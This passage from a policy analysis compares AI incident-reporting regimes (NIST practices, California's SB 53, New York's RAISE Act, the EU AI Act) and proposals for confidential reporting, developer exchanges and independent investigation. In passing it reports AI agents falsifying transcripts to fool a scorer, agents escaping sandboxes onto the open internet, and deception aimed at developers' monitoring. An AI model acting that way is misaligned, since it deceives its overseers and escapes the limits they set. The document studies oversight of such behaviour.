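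NIST is a promising recipient because, like NASA in aviation, it doesn't regulate the companies that would report to it. The NSA doesn't regulate them either, but it is an intelligence agency, and some foreign customers might not want their logs sent there. The practices give a company no immunity and, because they are voluntary, can't stop a court from ordering it to hand over its report. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, so a candid report of a gap could help someone sue the company.

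Aviation's system also sends warnings back out, and a company that reports to NIST will want to know what it gets in return. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a community of interest where organisations can exchange lessons, and to study what AI incident reports need to contain. The executive in TechRadar says the practices' stated audience leaves out companies an agent might hit, although they need the warnings most.

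### What the laws require

When Wei and Heim finished their study in November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had passed reporting requirements specifically for general-purpose AI. New York has since joined them. Whether a company must report a near miss depends mainly on how each law defines a reportable event.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if it causes no harm, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Developers have 15 days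 to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have set a much higher threshold for reports, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that near misses fall outside this definition. For high-risk AI systems, Article 73 allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report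 serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

None of these definitions would cover the invented case of an agent that nearly deleted a customer database. It is less clear whether California's law covers the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents falsified what their transcripts showed to fool a scorer, which looks like deception against the developer's monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But lawyers could dispute that, and whether the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

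Exceptions of this kind affect what companies report. Wei and Heim describe research on state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap. The same research found that mandatory reporting reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because firms took more care. A legal duty to report can therefore do some good, but companies will find cases that its definition does not cover.

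The laws also differ on whether anyone must explain which safeguard failed. California's basic report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and a statement of whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could complete it without mentioning a control. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, signatories' reports on a serious incident should include a root cause analysis that covers any failure or circumvention of their safeguards, along with related patterns such as data on near misses. A near miss alone doesn't trigger a report under the Code.

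Most industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary because the threshold for a legal requirement is hard to set. A low threshold would produce more reports than anybody could read, including every blocked attempt to open a web page, while a vague one would let companies decide that nothing qualified. The number of separate rules is also a burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents in the United States, spread over 22 agencies. A Senate bill would add another, according to The Vanguard USA, by giving large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

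### Confidential reports from individuals

One proposal is to build an AI equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by a body with no power to punish. Its main advantage is that people who know about a weak control but can't get anyone to act on it could report it. The Babcock & Wilcox engineers who warned about Davis-Besse could have written to someone outside the company, as could the OpenAI team that saw agents on the open internet in May.

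An individual's report would often lack evidence, because an engineer can describe what she saw but usually can't send the company's logs. The analysts would also need to understand agents well enough to recognise a hazard, and people who do are expensive to hire and often work for the companies concerned. As the railway scheme showed, a programme that companies don't support may collect very little. California already has to provide a hotline for public reports, so part of the infrastructure exists, but those reports go to the state government, which can also penalise the developer.

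Companies that use agents are a better place to start. There are enough of them for anonymity to work, their engineers see many of the same gaps, and most have no public relations reason to hide a stray password. They would need to be able to name the agent and hosting service involved for the warning to reach the right customers, though vendors might well object.

### Exchange among developers

Developers could also share near misses privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, already runs channels for sensitive information. Its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three things that members share: vulnerabilities in models, threats such as signs of an attack, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A new jailbreak clearly belongs on this list, but a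 developer's own broken monitor doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories, so the Forum would probably need a fourth to cover it.

Such an exchange could be fast and detailed because its members understand each other's systems and can agree to keep what they share secret. It might have helped Anthropic, Google and Meta, which shared Irregular as a supplier of test environments. If one of them had reported that an environment described as offline could reach the internet, the others could have checked theirs within a day.

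But a company can share only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took months to find its first cases. Until somebody detected a case, an exchange would have had nothing to share, so a search of old transcripts at any of the three labs would have helped more.

A private exchange also leaves out smaller developers, customers and people who could be harmed. Wei and Heim mention antitrust law as another uncertainty, because regulators may be suspicious when competitors meet to share information. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a legal duty to report. Members would talk more freely if a discussion had no legal consequences, but a group of companies could then know about a serious weakness for months while the government and the public did not.

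### Independent investigation with a right of access

Outside investigators could examine the most serious events. METR called for this in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to systematically record cases in which agents act against their intentions, and independent researchers to lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented 44 such cases at major developers, which is some evidence that they are common.

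METR also described the access that investigators would need. Its researchers soon went into OpenAI, on narrower terms.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model that most of the agents ran on |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 285 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, then about 1,300 on request |
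| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | No direct searches of OpenAI's systems |
| Findings on the safeguards in place and the planned repairs | Both outside the agreed scope |

The last row is the most serious gap in working out which control should have caught the event. The investigators could say a lot about what the agents did and why, but only OpenAI has examined its own alerts, its restart decision and its claim that a monitor would have paged staff a day early. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators admitted that worry about discouraging invitations to outside investigators had influenced some of their judgment calls. Even an honest investigator who depends on the next invitation would have the same worry.

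Critics quoted by Johnson argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security or incident response firms. Those firms have long experience in reconstructing intrusions and examining alerts, work that OpenAI's terms left out. They have much less experience in working out whether training rewarded a model for probing its surroundings. A team with both kinds of specialist would make more sense than one with only either kind.

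A right of access, like the NTSB's, would let investigators set their own scope and examine the safeguards without the company's consent. But they would also see model weights, training data and customers' conversations, which spies and competitors would want, so each extra person with access adds risk. A company may also record less if it expects its records to reach a public report. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

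The workload seems manageable if the threshold is high enough. By TechRadar's count, about 15 of the cases that labs disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. If each took five people two months, that would be 150 person-months of work in about four months, or around 38 full-time investigators. That is a small staff for a government agency, but many more investigators would be needed if the true number of cases is much higher. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes over the summer.

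A threshold based on outside harm would exclude nearly all near misses. Investigators could still take a few, choosing cases where the only remaining safeguard against serious damage by the agent was one untested control or a stranger's caution. To learn of these cases, a body of this kind would still depend on confidential reports and on companies that keep proper logs.

A report Johnson links to describes a bill in Congress that would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. Such a law would also need to set a minimum period for keeping records. The January incident at Anthropic came to light about seven months after it happened. If the company had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, investigators could have learned little about it, even with full legal powers.
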